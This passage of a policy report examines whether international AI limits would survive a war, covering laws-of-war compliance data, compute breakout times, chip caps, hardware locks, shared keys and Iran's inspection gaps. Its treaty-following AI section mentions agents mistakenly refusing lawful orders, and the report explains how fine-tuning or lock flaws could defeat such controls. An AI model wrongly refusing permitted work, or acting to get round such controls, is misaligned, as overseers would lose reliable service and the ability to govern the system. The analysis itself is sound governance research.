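Reciprocity can also lower standards. Brundage notes that, as of 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did so. One side's breach, or even a false report of one, could release everyone else from their commitments.

B also has to be able to recognise a breach. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the RAND collection, think ordinary arms control suits AI badly because civilian and military systems are so alike that inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to enforce standards, such as separate hardware, that would make military AI recognisable. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. But this cartel would have the problem Rotemberg and Saloner described, because military demand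 for AI would boom in a war and a company could make more money by ignoring the standards.

A state at war depends on its allies for weapons, money and intelligence, often more than it did in peacetime, so they can put pressure on it by threatening to withdraw that help. If A's allies threatened to withdraw help worth 25 to A, A would keep the flat limit, where its incentive to comply falls short by 22, but not the tighter one, where it falls short by 28.

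But A's allies also want it to win, so they may overlook a breach or even help with it, as the United States did when it sent Ukraine banned mines. An ally is more likely to object if the breach endangers the ally too, as it would if a frontier model escaped human control.

### Can the United States make its restraint believable?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a harder version of the problem, in which the United States is about to build AI powerful enough to overwhelm any other country. Its rivals might attack first, like B in Fearon's model, unless they believed the United States would leave them alone.

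Spending money to show good intentions would not convince rivals. A peaceful United States would pay to avoid an attack, but an aggressive one would pay at least as willingly, since it would have even more to gain once its AI was ready. The spending would not help meet the compliance test either, because a cost that a state pays whether or not it keeps its promise changes neither side of the inequality.

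A penalty that applies only when a state breaks its promise can work if it is large enough. Voters might impose it, but Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if their country gained by it. Foreign governments might also struggle to punish a country that had become so powerful.

Domestic law could add to the penalty. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress should require presidents to consult it before a first strike, and should narrow the exceptions that let them delay telling it about covert operations. Such laws would need careful wording. A failed bill from 2014 covered only combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. It might not have covered an AI-directed attack, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

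Law may work better on testing, since even the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive rules that Congress has made. If A's parliament had written the six months of tests into law, A's generals would need a parliamentary vote to get their drones early. They might well win that vote in the third week of a war, but parliament could refuse.

Patell and Guest also consider letting outsiders hold collateral. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. It is hard to say how many chips would be enough to deter a breach, because a country with very powerful AI might soon be rich enough to absorb the loss. It might also try to take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

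A treaty can also make the penalty automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant that no permanent member could use its veto to block the sanctions. An AI treaty could copy this rule, but the threat of sanctions would do little to deter a state at war that was already under them.

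Patell and Guest concede that none of this would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States could overwhelm it and wanted to. But a real rival would have doubts: it might doubt that an overwhelming advantage is possible, that the United States would gain one, or that it would use it. If the rival gave each of these three things an even chance, independently of the others, it would put its chance of being overwhelmed at one in eight, and modest measures might keep it from attacking.

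In their view, the United States is very unlikely to agree today to anything as drastic as letting another country hold its chips. A treaty that relied on this would need the chips in place before any fighting began, since a government at war would be even less willing to send them abroad.

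## How well have states obeyed rules that apply in war?

States have a mixed record of obeying wartime rules, though if no outside authority enforces those rules, states would be expected to break them whenever they benefit. Over the past century, belligerents have mostly kept the ban on poison gas but often ignored the rules that protect civilians. Researchers disagree about whether signing a treaty made much difference. Almost all of their evidence concerns how armies fight, so it bears more directly on the use of autonomous weapons than on limits on AI training.

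### Scoring a century of wars

The political scientist James Morrow has made the most thorough attempt to measure compliance, and published early results in 2007. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), a draft of his book *Order within Anarchy* (2014), covers the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and a research assistant, Hyeran Jo, took each pair of states that fought and scored how each treated the other on issues such as prisoners, gas and bombing. For example, France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners are separate cases.

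They relied mainly on historians' accounts to judge how serious and how frequent the violations were, and then sorted 947 cases into four levels:

| Level of compliance | Violations | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None reported | 41% |
| High | Minor, or serious but infrequent | 32% |
| Low | Serious and common, but the rule still had some effect | 21% |
| None | Serious and very frequent | 6% |

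How well states complied depended more on the issue than on anything else. They complied best with rules on chemical and biological weapons, followed by rules on ceasefires, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and, last, civilians.

The record on gas may overstate how well states complied. When specialist histories mentioned no use of gas, Morrow and Jo counted that as full compliance, even if the state had no gas to use. Gas was also less useful than its reputation suggests, because troops with masks could survive it. States may have kept this rule partly because they gave up little by doing so.

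Morrow explains the ranking mainly by who can break each rule. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. The enemy may not be able to tell whether a government ordered the killing or was trying to prevent it, and may retaliate against a government that meant to comply.

Still, compliance was worse when violations were state policy. It was low or absent in 58 percent of those cases, compared with a third of the cases where soldiers had acted on their own.

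### An eye for an eye

The two sides in a war usually behaved about equally well or badly. On a given issue, their scores differed by more than one level only 7 percent of the time. Once one side had broken a rule, the other had about a five in six chance of breaking it too within five days. This looks like retaliation, but Morrow could not trace individual acts and responses, so heavy fighting might instead have led both armies to break the same rule in the same week.

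Some states did not respond in kind to violations because they couldn't. Ethiopia had too few aircraft to answer Italian bombing in the 1930s, and China had no chemical weapons when Japan began using gas widely against it in 1937. States also did not regularly answer a violation on one issue with a violation on another. An AI treaty that relied on one state to punish another might therefore depend on whether the punishing state could respond with AI of its own.

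Reciprocity also fails when a rule favours one side. In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, the law professor Eric Posner notes that a state may break a rule that puts it at a disadvantage even if it expects the enemy to break it too. For example, if state A had five times as many chips as state B, a ceiling on training runs would constrain A more than B, and A might prefer a war in which neither side obeyed it.

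### Does it help if both sides have ratified?

States were somewhat more likely to comply fully when both sides had ratified the latest treaty, and each side's behaviour then followed the other's more closely. These differences appeared only when Morrow adjusted for the issue, the enemy's conduct and other factors. Without the adjustment, states complied fully in 42 percent of cases where both sides had ratified and in 39 percent of the others. Compliance was worst when only one side had ratified, which is a bad sign for an AI treaty that a major power refuses to join.

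In the Second World War, about 4 percent of western prisoners in German camps died, compared with 57 percent of Soviet prisoners, according to *Gaming the Laws of War*, the legal scholar Adam Chilton's review of Morrow's book. Germany and the western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, while the Soviet Union had not. But the Nazis also regarded Slavs as racially inferior and were fighting to conquer and depopulate Soviet land, so they would probably have let Soviet prisoners starve even if the Soviet Union had ratified the treaties.

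### Did treaties protect civilians?

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and estimated how many civilians each side killed on purpose. It found no evidence that members of the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer than non-members. This was also true of democracies that had joined and of wars in which both sides had joined. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and wars for ambitious goals such as conquest. They seem to have done so when they thought it would force the enemy to surrender or damage its war economy.

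The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Valentino and colleagues looked only at deliberate killing of civilians, which is part of the issue where Morrow found the worst compliance. Morrow combined eight issues, so a treaty effect on gas or ceasefires could raise average compliance even if treaties did nothing for civilians. The studies also measure outcomes differently. Valentino and colleagues counted deaths, which gives great weight to a few enormous massacres, whereas Morrow's scale puts all the worst cases in a single category.

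Governments also choose which treaties to join, which complicates both studies. A government that already intends to treat prisoners well loses little by ratifying a treaty on prisoners, and its later good conduct may have nothing to do with the treaty. Morrow largely accepts this. As Chilton explains the theory, ratification reveals what a state is willing to do but does not change what it wants. If that is right, pressuring a reluctant government into signing an AI treaty would give its rivals little evidence of how it would behave in a war.

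This selection makes the result on civilians more discouraging, because if the more humane governments were the ones that joined, members should have killed fewer civilians even if the treaties had no effect. Joining may be a poor predictor of how a government will treat enemy civilians. Or states that expected terrible wars may have been especially keen to have rules, which could hide a real benefit from the treaties.

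Governments also choose what to write treaties about. No treaty specifically on aerial bombing came into force during the period Morrow studied, possibly because air forces planned to bomb cities. Similarly, states may accept only the AI limits they expect to be easy to keep, and good compliance with those would not show that states would keep harder ones.

More recent wars are hard to use as a test because every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions, leaving no non-members for comparison. Dawan Africa's *International humanitarian law at breaking point* (2026) describes a survey of 23 recent armed conflicts, published in February 2026 by the Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute for humanitarian law. The Academy estimated that well over 100,000 civilians had died in each of 2024 and 2025, and warned that the law was close to a "critical breaking point". The survey is strong evidence that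 joining a treaty does not guarantee restraint. But it cannot show how many people would have died without the law, and some of these deaths may have come from lawful attacks.

Pressure from other countries may help keep states to the rules. Prorok and Appel (2014), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, argue that states at war are more likely to spare civilians if they have good reason to expect that outsiders will punish them otherwise. The threat of punishment could also help keep states to AI limits, though outsiders would first have to find out about violations.

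### What armies are used to

Reciprocity cannot explain every case. In 1930 the United States agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. It abandoned the rule shortly after Pearl Harbor, although Japanese submarines could have done serious damage to American supply ships in return. Japan's navy did not wage a similar campaign and mostly saved its submarines for attacking warships.

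Armed forces' habits may explain such choices better. In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro (1995) examined why the countries fighting the Second World War avoided gas but ended up bombing cities and sinking merchant ships. He argues that each government's preferences came largely from its military's organisational culture, meaning its beliefs and customs about how to fight. Britain's air force believed in bombing an enemy's homeland long before the war, while neither the British nor the German army had built its plans around gas. But both also feared retaliation with gas, so their avoidance of it fits Morrow's account as well.

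If Legro is right, armies will find it easier to keep an AI limit that they accept before organising themselves around what it restricts. The United States is already creating a command for autonomous warfare. Once thousands of officers have built careers on fielding drones quickly, they will probably resist a rule that slows them down, whatever the enemy does.

### What would an enemy see?

When German troops released chlorine near Ypres in April 1915, the soldiers opposite could see the cloud coming, yet Britain took five months to respond with gas of its own. Germany argued that it hadn't broken the law, because the Hague rules banned projectiles that spread gas and it had released the gas from cylinders. An AI treaty would lead to similar arguments. For instance, A might claim that three training runs were separate, each below the ceiling, even though it later combined their results.

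B would also first have to know about the runs. If A trained a model with ten times the permitted compute, there would be no immediate effect at the front. Months later B might notice that A's software had improved, but it could not easily tell whether A had used more compute, found a better algorithm or stolen another country's model. Satellites can detect a large new data centre from its buildings and power supply, but not what its chips are computing.

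A skipped test is harder still to detect. Suppose A's drones attack one of B's ambulances. B cannot see A's test records, so it cannot tell whether A skipped a test, the software had a fault that six months of testing would also have missed, or an officer chose the target deliberately. Soldiers who disobey orders already make it hard to judge a government's intentions, and autonomous weapons add mistakes that nobody intended. B might retaliate for an accident or believe A's false claim that a deliberate attack was an accident.

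### Who could break the limit?

A large training run needs thousands of chips and senior approval, so a training ceiling resembles the ban on gas in this respect. Morrow found that on issues where leaders or officers controlled most violations, both sides complied fully in 57 percent of cases if both had ratified, compared with 37 percent if neither had. But when someone did break one of these rules, ratification did not make the violations milder. That matters if the purpose of an AI limit is to prevent a catastrophe, because an army can survive a gas attack, but one forbidden training run might produce the system the treaty was meant to prevent.

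Many more people can cut a test short, including programme managers, contractors and, in Ukraine, the small firms that keep retraining drone software. A government might sincerely order them all to finish their tests and still fail to make them do it.

Autonomous weapons fall somewhere between these cases. If any drone crew can switch on automatic targeting, a rule against it will be about as hard to enforce as the rules on prisoners. A government could make the software require a code from headquarters, much as soldiers need their commanders to issue gas. This would keep crews from breaking the rule on their own, but headquarters could still send the code.

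A state's risk of breaking a given rule for the first time was highest on the first day of a war and fell by more than half within a month. Some of this fall was probably because the states most inclined to cheat did so at once, leaving the more restrained ones. Still, if a panel took a week to decide whether a war had triggered stricter AI limits, the decision could come after some of the days when violations are most likely.

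Losing states start breaking rules out of desperation less often than one might expect. Morrow found only nine cases in which a side began serious violations of a rule after both sides had kept it for at least a year. The war was roughly even in five of them. The violator had clearly been beaten in only one, when Serbia forced Austro-Hungarian prisoners to march over the Albanian mountains with its retreating army in 1915. Overall, however, losing states did have somewhat worse records.

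### Which AI limits look like the better-kept rules?

| AI limit | Who could break it | What an enemy would see | Likely record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large new data centres | Governments and big companies | The building | Closer to the better-kept rules |
| Ceiling on training runs | Governments and big companies | Little, until a better model appears | Mixed: few people could break it, but they could hide it |
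| No military use of models that fail safety tests | Senior officials, then many users | Little | Mixed, and worse once many units have the model |
| No autonomous attacks on people in towns | Drone crews, unless the software prevents it | The attack, but not who chose the target | Closer to the rules on civilians |
| No waived or shortened tests | Many officials and contractors | Almost nothing | Probably among the worst-kept |

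This ranking is awkward for the narrow tightening clause, which would keep the training ceiling unchanged in wartime but tighten the rules on testing and autonomous weapons. A's generals could skip four months of tests without B finding out, so B could not retaliate.

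## Can physical limits make racing slow even if the promise fails?

A's generals can skip four months of tests in secret, but they cannot produce thousands of chips overnight for a large training run. In peacetime, a treaty could limit the number of such chips or require that they be scattered or locked. A might still break its promise, but it would gain less by doing so.

These measures would also lengthen the response window, the time other states have to act after a violation starts and before it becomes decisive. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term "Off Switch" for the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt AI development on demand. They want governments to build it in advance, even without agreement that a halt is necessary.

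### How long would a breakout take?

The length of a training run is the total computation divided by the number of chips and by the work each chip does per second. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that A gets 40 percent of that speed:

| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
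|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

The efficiency assumptions in MIRI's draft treaty are more generous and make all these times 2.5 times shorter.

The draft's 16-chip limit on undeclared clusters therefore works well against secret training. But the draft doesn't limit how many chips a declared site can hold, because inspectors watch them there. If A threw out the inspectors and seized a site with 100,000 chips, it could pass the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP within a working day. A month later it could have a model trained with a hundred times as much compute as the ceiling allows.

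Lowering the ceiling in wartime would not help. If the ceiling were 10^23 FLOP, A would pass it in 42 minutes instead of seven hours. But halving A's chips would double the time it needs for any run. Once a state stops obeying the treaty, the number of chips it has matters far more than the rule on how it may use them.

Scher and colleagues concede that existing chips may make breakout time too short. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI.

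The table counts only the time the chips spend computing. A would also need data, working code and engineers, and its first attempt might fail. Barnett and Scher's list of open research questions includes how long a state would need to make its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability. But a government that planned to break the treaty could prepare much of this beforehand.

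Better algorithms, however, would speed up racing. If they keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then in three years 16 chips could train a model in 67 days that matches one needing 10^24 FLOP today. To give the same protection, the limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to fewer than two within two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

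### What could slow it down?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI through its hardware. A "deployable" mechanism already has working systems or prototypes, and engineers could build a "near-term" one without fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to being built. The table uses Ansari's April 2026 ratings where they exist. Ansari did not rate foreign sites or treaty-following AI.

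| Safeguard | What it slows | Main cost | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on total chips | Any large run on seized chips | Less computing for ordinary AI services | Inspections deployable; chip registry near-term |
| Limits on links between chips | Combining many chips for one run | Hampers other large scientific computing | Limits outside the chip near-term; built-in limits speculative |
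| Limits on chip factories | Adding chips during a long war | Fewer chips for everyone | Monitoring and equipment controls deployable |
| Chips kept in other states | Seizing a large stock at home | The host gains power over the owner | Technically simple, but politically difficult |
| Hardware locks with expiring approval | Using chips after approval ends | Years of development, and dependence on renewals | Requires R&D |
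| Keys held by several states | Approving one's own training runs | Deadlock and loss of sovereignty | Speculative |
| Treaty-following AI | Using AI agents to break the treaty | Mistaken refusals | Early research |

### Fewer chips and slower links

A cap on chips needs no new technology in the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think good supply-chain tracking would be enough to enforce the cap. They expect a census to find most existing chips, because a few large companies own them, but doubt it could rule out a secret government data centre.

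The cap on chips would have to be very low. Suppose other states need six months to respond to a breakout. To keep A from reaching 10^24 FLOP in that time, the treaty could leave it only about 160 chips, too few to offer AI services to a whole country. To keep A from reaching 10^26 FLOP, the treaty could leave it about 16,000. A cap on chips can therefore protect a high ceiling if countries accept painful cuts, but it can protect the draft's low ceiling only if they give up most of their AI.

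Slower links between chips might avoid that choice. During training, chips constantly send each other large numbers of corrections to the model's settings, but to answer a user's question they need to send little more than text to the outside world. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. One such group would take about seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the groups really couldn't work together, A couldn't reach that total any sooner by seizing more of them.

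But A could replace the slow cables with fast ones. Chips with a built-in limit would prevent this, but nobody makes them. Developers are also learning to train models over slow connections. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion adjustable settings using computers on different continents and ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models were much smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with them. If it can, limits on connection speed will become much less useful.

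### Factories and foreign sites

Limits on chip factories would not affect the chips A already owns, but they would keep A from adding many more during a long war. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that inspectors had found compliant. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could spread out the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make the chips alone.

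This would give every member some hold over the others, and also a reason to build a complete industry of its own. Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's chip-making. The same factories also supply other industries, so a limit meant for AI could cause shortages there.

Patell and Guest suggested keeping chips in other countries as collateral. This would also lengthen breakout time by leaving fewer chips at home. Cloud customers already use distant chips, and cloud companies can cut off anyone who breaks their rules.

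A would have to keep a very large share of its chips abroad. If it moved half of its 100,000 chips, it would need 14 hours instead of seven to reach 10^24 FLOP. To make a run of 10^26 FLOP take a year, A could keep only about 8,000 chips at home. That would leave 92 percent of its computing power under a foreign government's control, and that government might copy A's models or side with B. A country that saw war coming might try to bring the chips home first, so the treaty would need to restrict that too.

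### Locks that need regular approval

A hardware lock is a mechanism in or around AI chips that blocks forbidden uses or requires regular outside approval to keep the chips running. In the simplest version, described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a digital licence would unlock a set amount of computation, after which the chip would stop or slow down until its operator obtained another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue the licences, and it could refuse to renew them if the risks grew.

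*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs to work. A block counts down an allowance as the chip computes, and it accepts a new licence only if the digital signature is genuine. If the allowance runs out, the block switches off its circuitry and the chip fails. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5 percent of the transistors on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once designers add protection against tampering.

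How well a licence works depends on how much computing it permits. Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example of how long one set of rules might remain valid on a chip. If operating licences lasted that long, A could wait for a renewal, seize its 100,000 chips and finish three runs of 10^26 FLOP before the chips stopped. To keep the same chips below 10^24 FLOP, each licence could cover at most seven hours of work. Every company that relied on those chips would then need several new approvals a day.

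It also matters whether an expired licence stops the chip or only slows it. One design would cut the chip to 1 percent of its normal speed. At that speed, 100,000 chips would do as much work as 1,000 normal ones, which is still enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

Another kind of lock would block large training runs at all times but allow other work. Aarne and Petrie describe a second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, that checks what the chip is doing. Its rules could change only if most or all of the participating governments signed the change. If A announced that it had left the treaty, its existing chips would stay locked. It would have to make new chips without the lock, which would take time and might warn the others.

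However, a lock could also help a cheat. If A secretly found a flaw and unlocked all its chips at once, A would race ahead while B's chips stayed locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that relies only on verification may be more stable, since B could respond as soon as it discovered the breach. A lock seems more useful when a few hours or days of cheating could be decisive, because a response after B discovered the breach would come too late.

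None of this will be ready soon. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work started at the end of 2026, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, which would shorten the wait. Early versions would probably be less secure.

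### Who holds the keys?

If A's own government issued the licences, it could approve whatever it liked in a war. The alternative is to let several states hold the keys, so that chips run only with enough digital signatures. The voting rule then decides how much the lock is worth. Suppose A, B, C and two other states each hold one key:

- If all five must sign, B alone can shut down A's chips, and A can do the same to B.
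- If one signature is enough, A can sign for itself and the lock does nothing.
- If three must sign, A needs two other states to agree.

Aarne and Petrie consider letting any one of several major states renew an operating licence, so that disabling a country's chips would require all of them to refuse. This protects countries from abuse, but any state that holds a key can keep its own chips running. They would require every keyholder to sign changes to the rules, but would let a majority extend the existing rules so that one state could not threaten the whole system by refusing to sign.

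No one has built a prototype of shared control over training runs. Ansari lists basic unanswered design questions, including who chooses the keyholders and what should happen if one of them doesn't reply. The political problem may be harder, because a major power would have to let foreign governments decide whether its data centres keep working, and many of those data centres would also serve its banks and hospitals.

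### AI that refuses to break the treaty

A state may also want AI agents to do some of the work of a breakout, such as writing training code or managing the chips. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes designing agents to follow their users' instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. If A ordered such an agent to start a forbidden training run, the agent would refuse. Military agents could be designed the same way. If a treaty banned autonomous attacks on people in towns, an agent that planned drone missions would refuse to plan such an attack.

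This would slow A only if its human staff could not easily do the work themselves. The agent would also need to interpret the treaty and know facts such as whether a wartime clause had taken effect. A cautious agent might refuse lawful orders during an attack, while a permissive one might accept its government's claim that there was no war.

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that developers could probably make the AI of the time follow such principles after a few years of research, but that this might be extremely difficult with more capable systems. Even if they succeed, a government that possesses the model can retrain it. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, or further training to adjust a finished model, usually takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, that is less than 10^22 FLOP, which 100,000 chips could do in about four minutes and 16 chips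 in 18 days. Treaty-following AI therefore needs locks on the hardware, or some other way to keep a government from changing the model.

### Gan's clock

Chips matter even while every country keeps its promise. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that agree to pause the development of more capable AI. Neither improves its best model during the pause, but both keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. Their research capacity doubles only once a year because extra compute brings diminishing returns.

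Suppose the follower secretly starts developing better models again. It advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from what the leader has already done. In Gan's calibration, learning from the leader provides 81 percent of its progress at first, but contributes less as the gap closes. The follower therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap if it cheats at the start of the pause. If it waits, it will have more chips and can catch up faster:

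| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Months needed to catch up | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | No |

The last column depends on the cost of monitoring. In the model, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't find out in time. If the other side finds out in time, both race and the cheater gets 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent.

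Let *m* be the average number of discoveries a month that the monitoring would produce, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. This limits *m* to 0.0556, so the response window must be at least

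0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

These numbers are illustrative and do not forecast how long a treaty would last. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the payoffs and monitoring cost without evidence of their real values. If the monitoring cost is halved, the agreement holds until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9. If it is doubled, the agreement cannot hold even at the start. The agreement also cannot hold at the original cost if the follower has as much compute as the leader, because the follower would then catch up in 4.4 months. The standard for deterrence is also low, because about two-thirds of attempts to cheat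 would succeed at a 32 percent chance of discovery.

Gan does not model a war, but the same formula shows how much one could change the result. If fighting raised the payoff for undetected cheating from 3.2 to 4 and changed nothing else, the countries would need a response window of about 12.5 months. The follower could catch up in 12 months, so the agreement would fail on the first day.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. As long as chips accumulate during a pause, each country has less and less time to respond, even though nobody's AI has improved. The follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking if the treaty froze the number and quality of chips, but would keep shrinking if it limited only training.

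### Models that already exist

Most of these safeguards slow new training. A war is more likely to make a government rush an existing model into service, and the safeguards do much less to stop that. MIRI's draft restricts training but lets people keep running models they already have. Scher and colleagues accept that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, a treaty would also have to control its use, which would require more intrusive measures.

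A cap on chips limits how many copies of a model an army can run, and a lock that disables a chip also stops any model running on it. But a few copies might be enough to find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. Developers can also get better results from a finished model, without new training, by letting it compute for longer on each problem.

A's drones would escape almost all of these limits. Their software already exists, and it runs on small chips inside the drones, not in a data centre. Aarne and Petrie consider putting locks in military drones, but they have not yet worked out how a treaty could stop an army from swapping the locked chip for an ordinary one when war breaks out. Even if A had no large data centres, its air force could send the swarm to the front with four months of tests still to run.

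## Would inspections, locks and data centres survive the start of a war?

A safeguard that works in peacetime may fail in the first week of a war. Inspectors leave when bombs start to fall, a government under attack may refuse to wait for foreign approval before using its own chips, and its enemy may bomb the data centres. The attacks on Iran in June 2025 and the war that began in February 2026 show what can happen to inspections and data centres. No war has tested the kind of hardware lock a treaty would need, because nobody has built one yet.

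### Inspectors in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Rauf (2025), a former head of the agency's verification and security policy, writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the IAEA carried out hundreds of inspections a year in Iran, which took more than 1,000 person-days.

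In the last days before the bombing, inspectors visited the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June 2025 and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran's three known enrichment plants then held over 20,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it.

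Israel attacked on 13 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives most of the later dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | Israel attacks, and the IAEA stops inspections |
| End of June 2025 | The IAEA withdraws all its inspectors for their safety |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran enacts a law suspending cooperation |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
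| 20 November 2025 | Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack, and inspections stop again |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Inspectors visit the Bushehr nuclear power plant |

PBS reported that between the two rounds of fighting, Iran let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged facilities at least once, but into none of the bombed ones. In November 2026 the IAEA's head told its board that Bushehr was the only site inspectors had visited in the last quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*).

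Nobody outside Iran can account for its uranium enriched to 60 percent. Rauf estimates it would fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm wide. On the day of the first attack, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, so Iran may have moved the uranium. Early in 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

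Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first. Seventeen months later they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The IAEA itself withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June, so a stricter duty to admit them would not have kept them there. Iran then kept them out of the bombed sites. It argues that its inspection agreement has no provisions for wartime, and in February 2026 it called normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA replies that Iran may not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. An AI treaty could avoid part of this dispute by specifying how soon inspectors must return after a ceasefire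 and who guarantees their safety.

Iran is an unusual case because it had been restricting inspections for years, and one of the governments now demanding access, the United States, had bombed the sites in question. But a country at war may often suspect that inspectors' findings will reach its enemy. Russia also refused American inspections under New START without being at war with the United States.

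### Counting chips after the inspectors leave

During a 17-month gap in inspections, about 55 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP at the chip speed assumed earlier, and about 5,500 could reach 10^26. A large data centre that stayed intact could pass 10^24 FLOP within hours.

Bombing would make the count harder. If A reported that a raid had destroyed a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to make sure that A had not removed 55 of them beforehand. In Iran, inspectors would have to search through broken concrete, unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds, but they could at least look for the traces that uranium leaves. In 2019 and 2020, samples from three Iranian sites revealed nuclear work that had ended in the early 2000s. A forbidden training run would leave no comparable evidence in the room that had housed the chips. Power use would not reveal 55 H100s either, because they draw only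 about as much as 15 electric kettles.

AI chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, since chips and centrifuges are both machines that a state can move and keep making. The IAEA had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production long before the bombing, because Iran closed the workshops to inspectors in February 2021 and removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022. The agency says it will never be able to fill the gap in its records. A register of AI chips would therefore have to start at the factory and stay up to date, because a count lost in peacetime will be no easier to reconstruct during a war.

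### How long would a lock hold?

A hardware lock can keep working after the inspectors have gone. But a state that physically holds the chips may be able to defeat the lock given enough time, so a treaty should rely on locks only for delay and warning. Nobody knows how long the delay would be. A three-month delay would have outlasted the 12 days of fighting in June 2025, but not the full-scale war in Ukraine, which has lasted nearly five years. A state could also start trying to defeat the lock in secret before the war, which would shorten the delay once fighting began.

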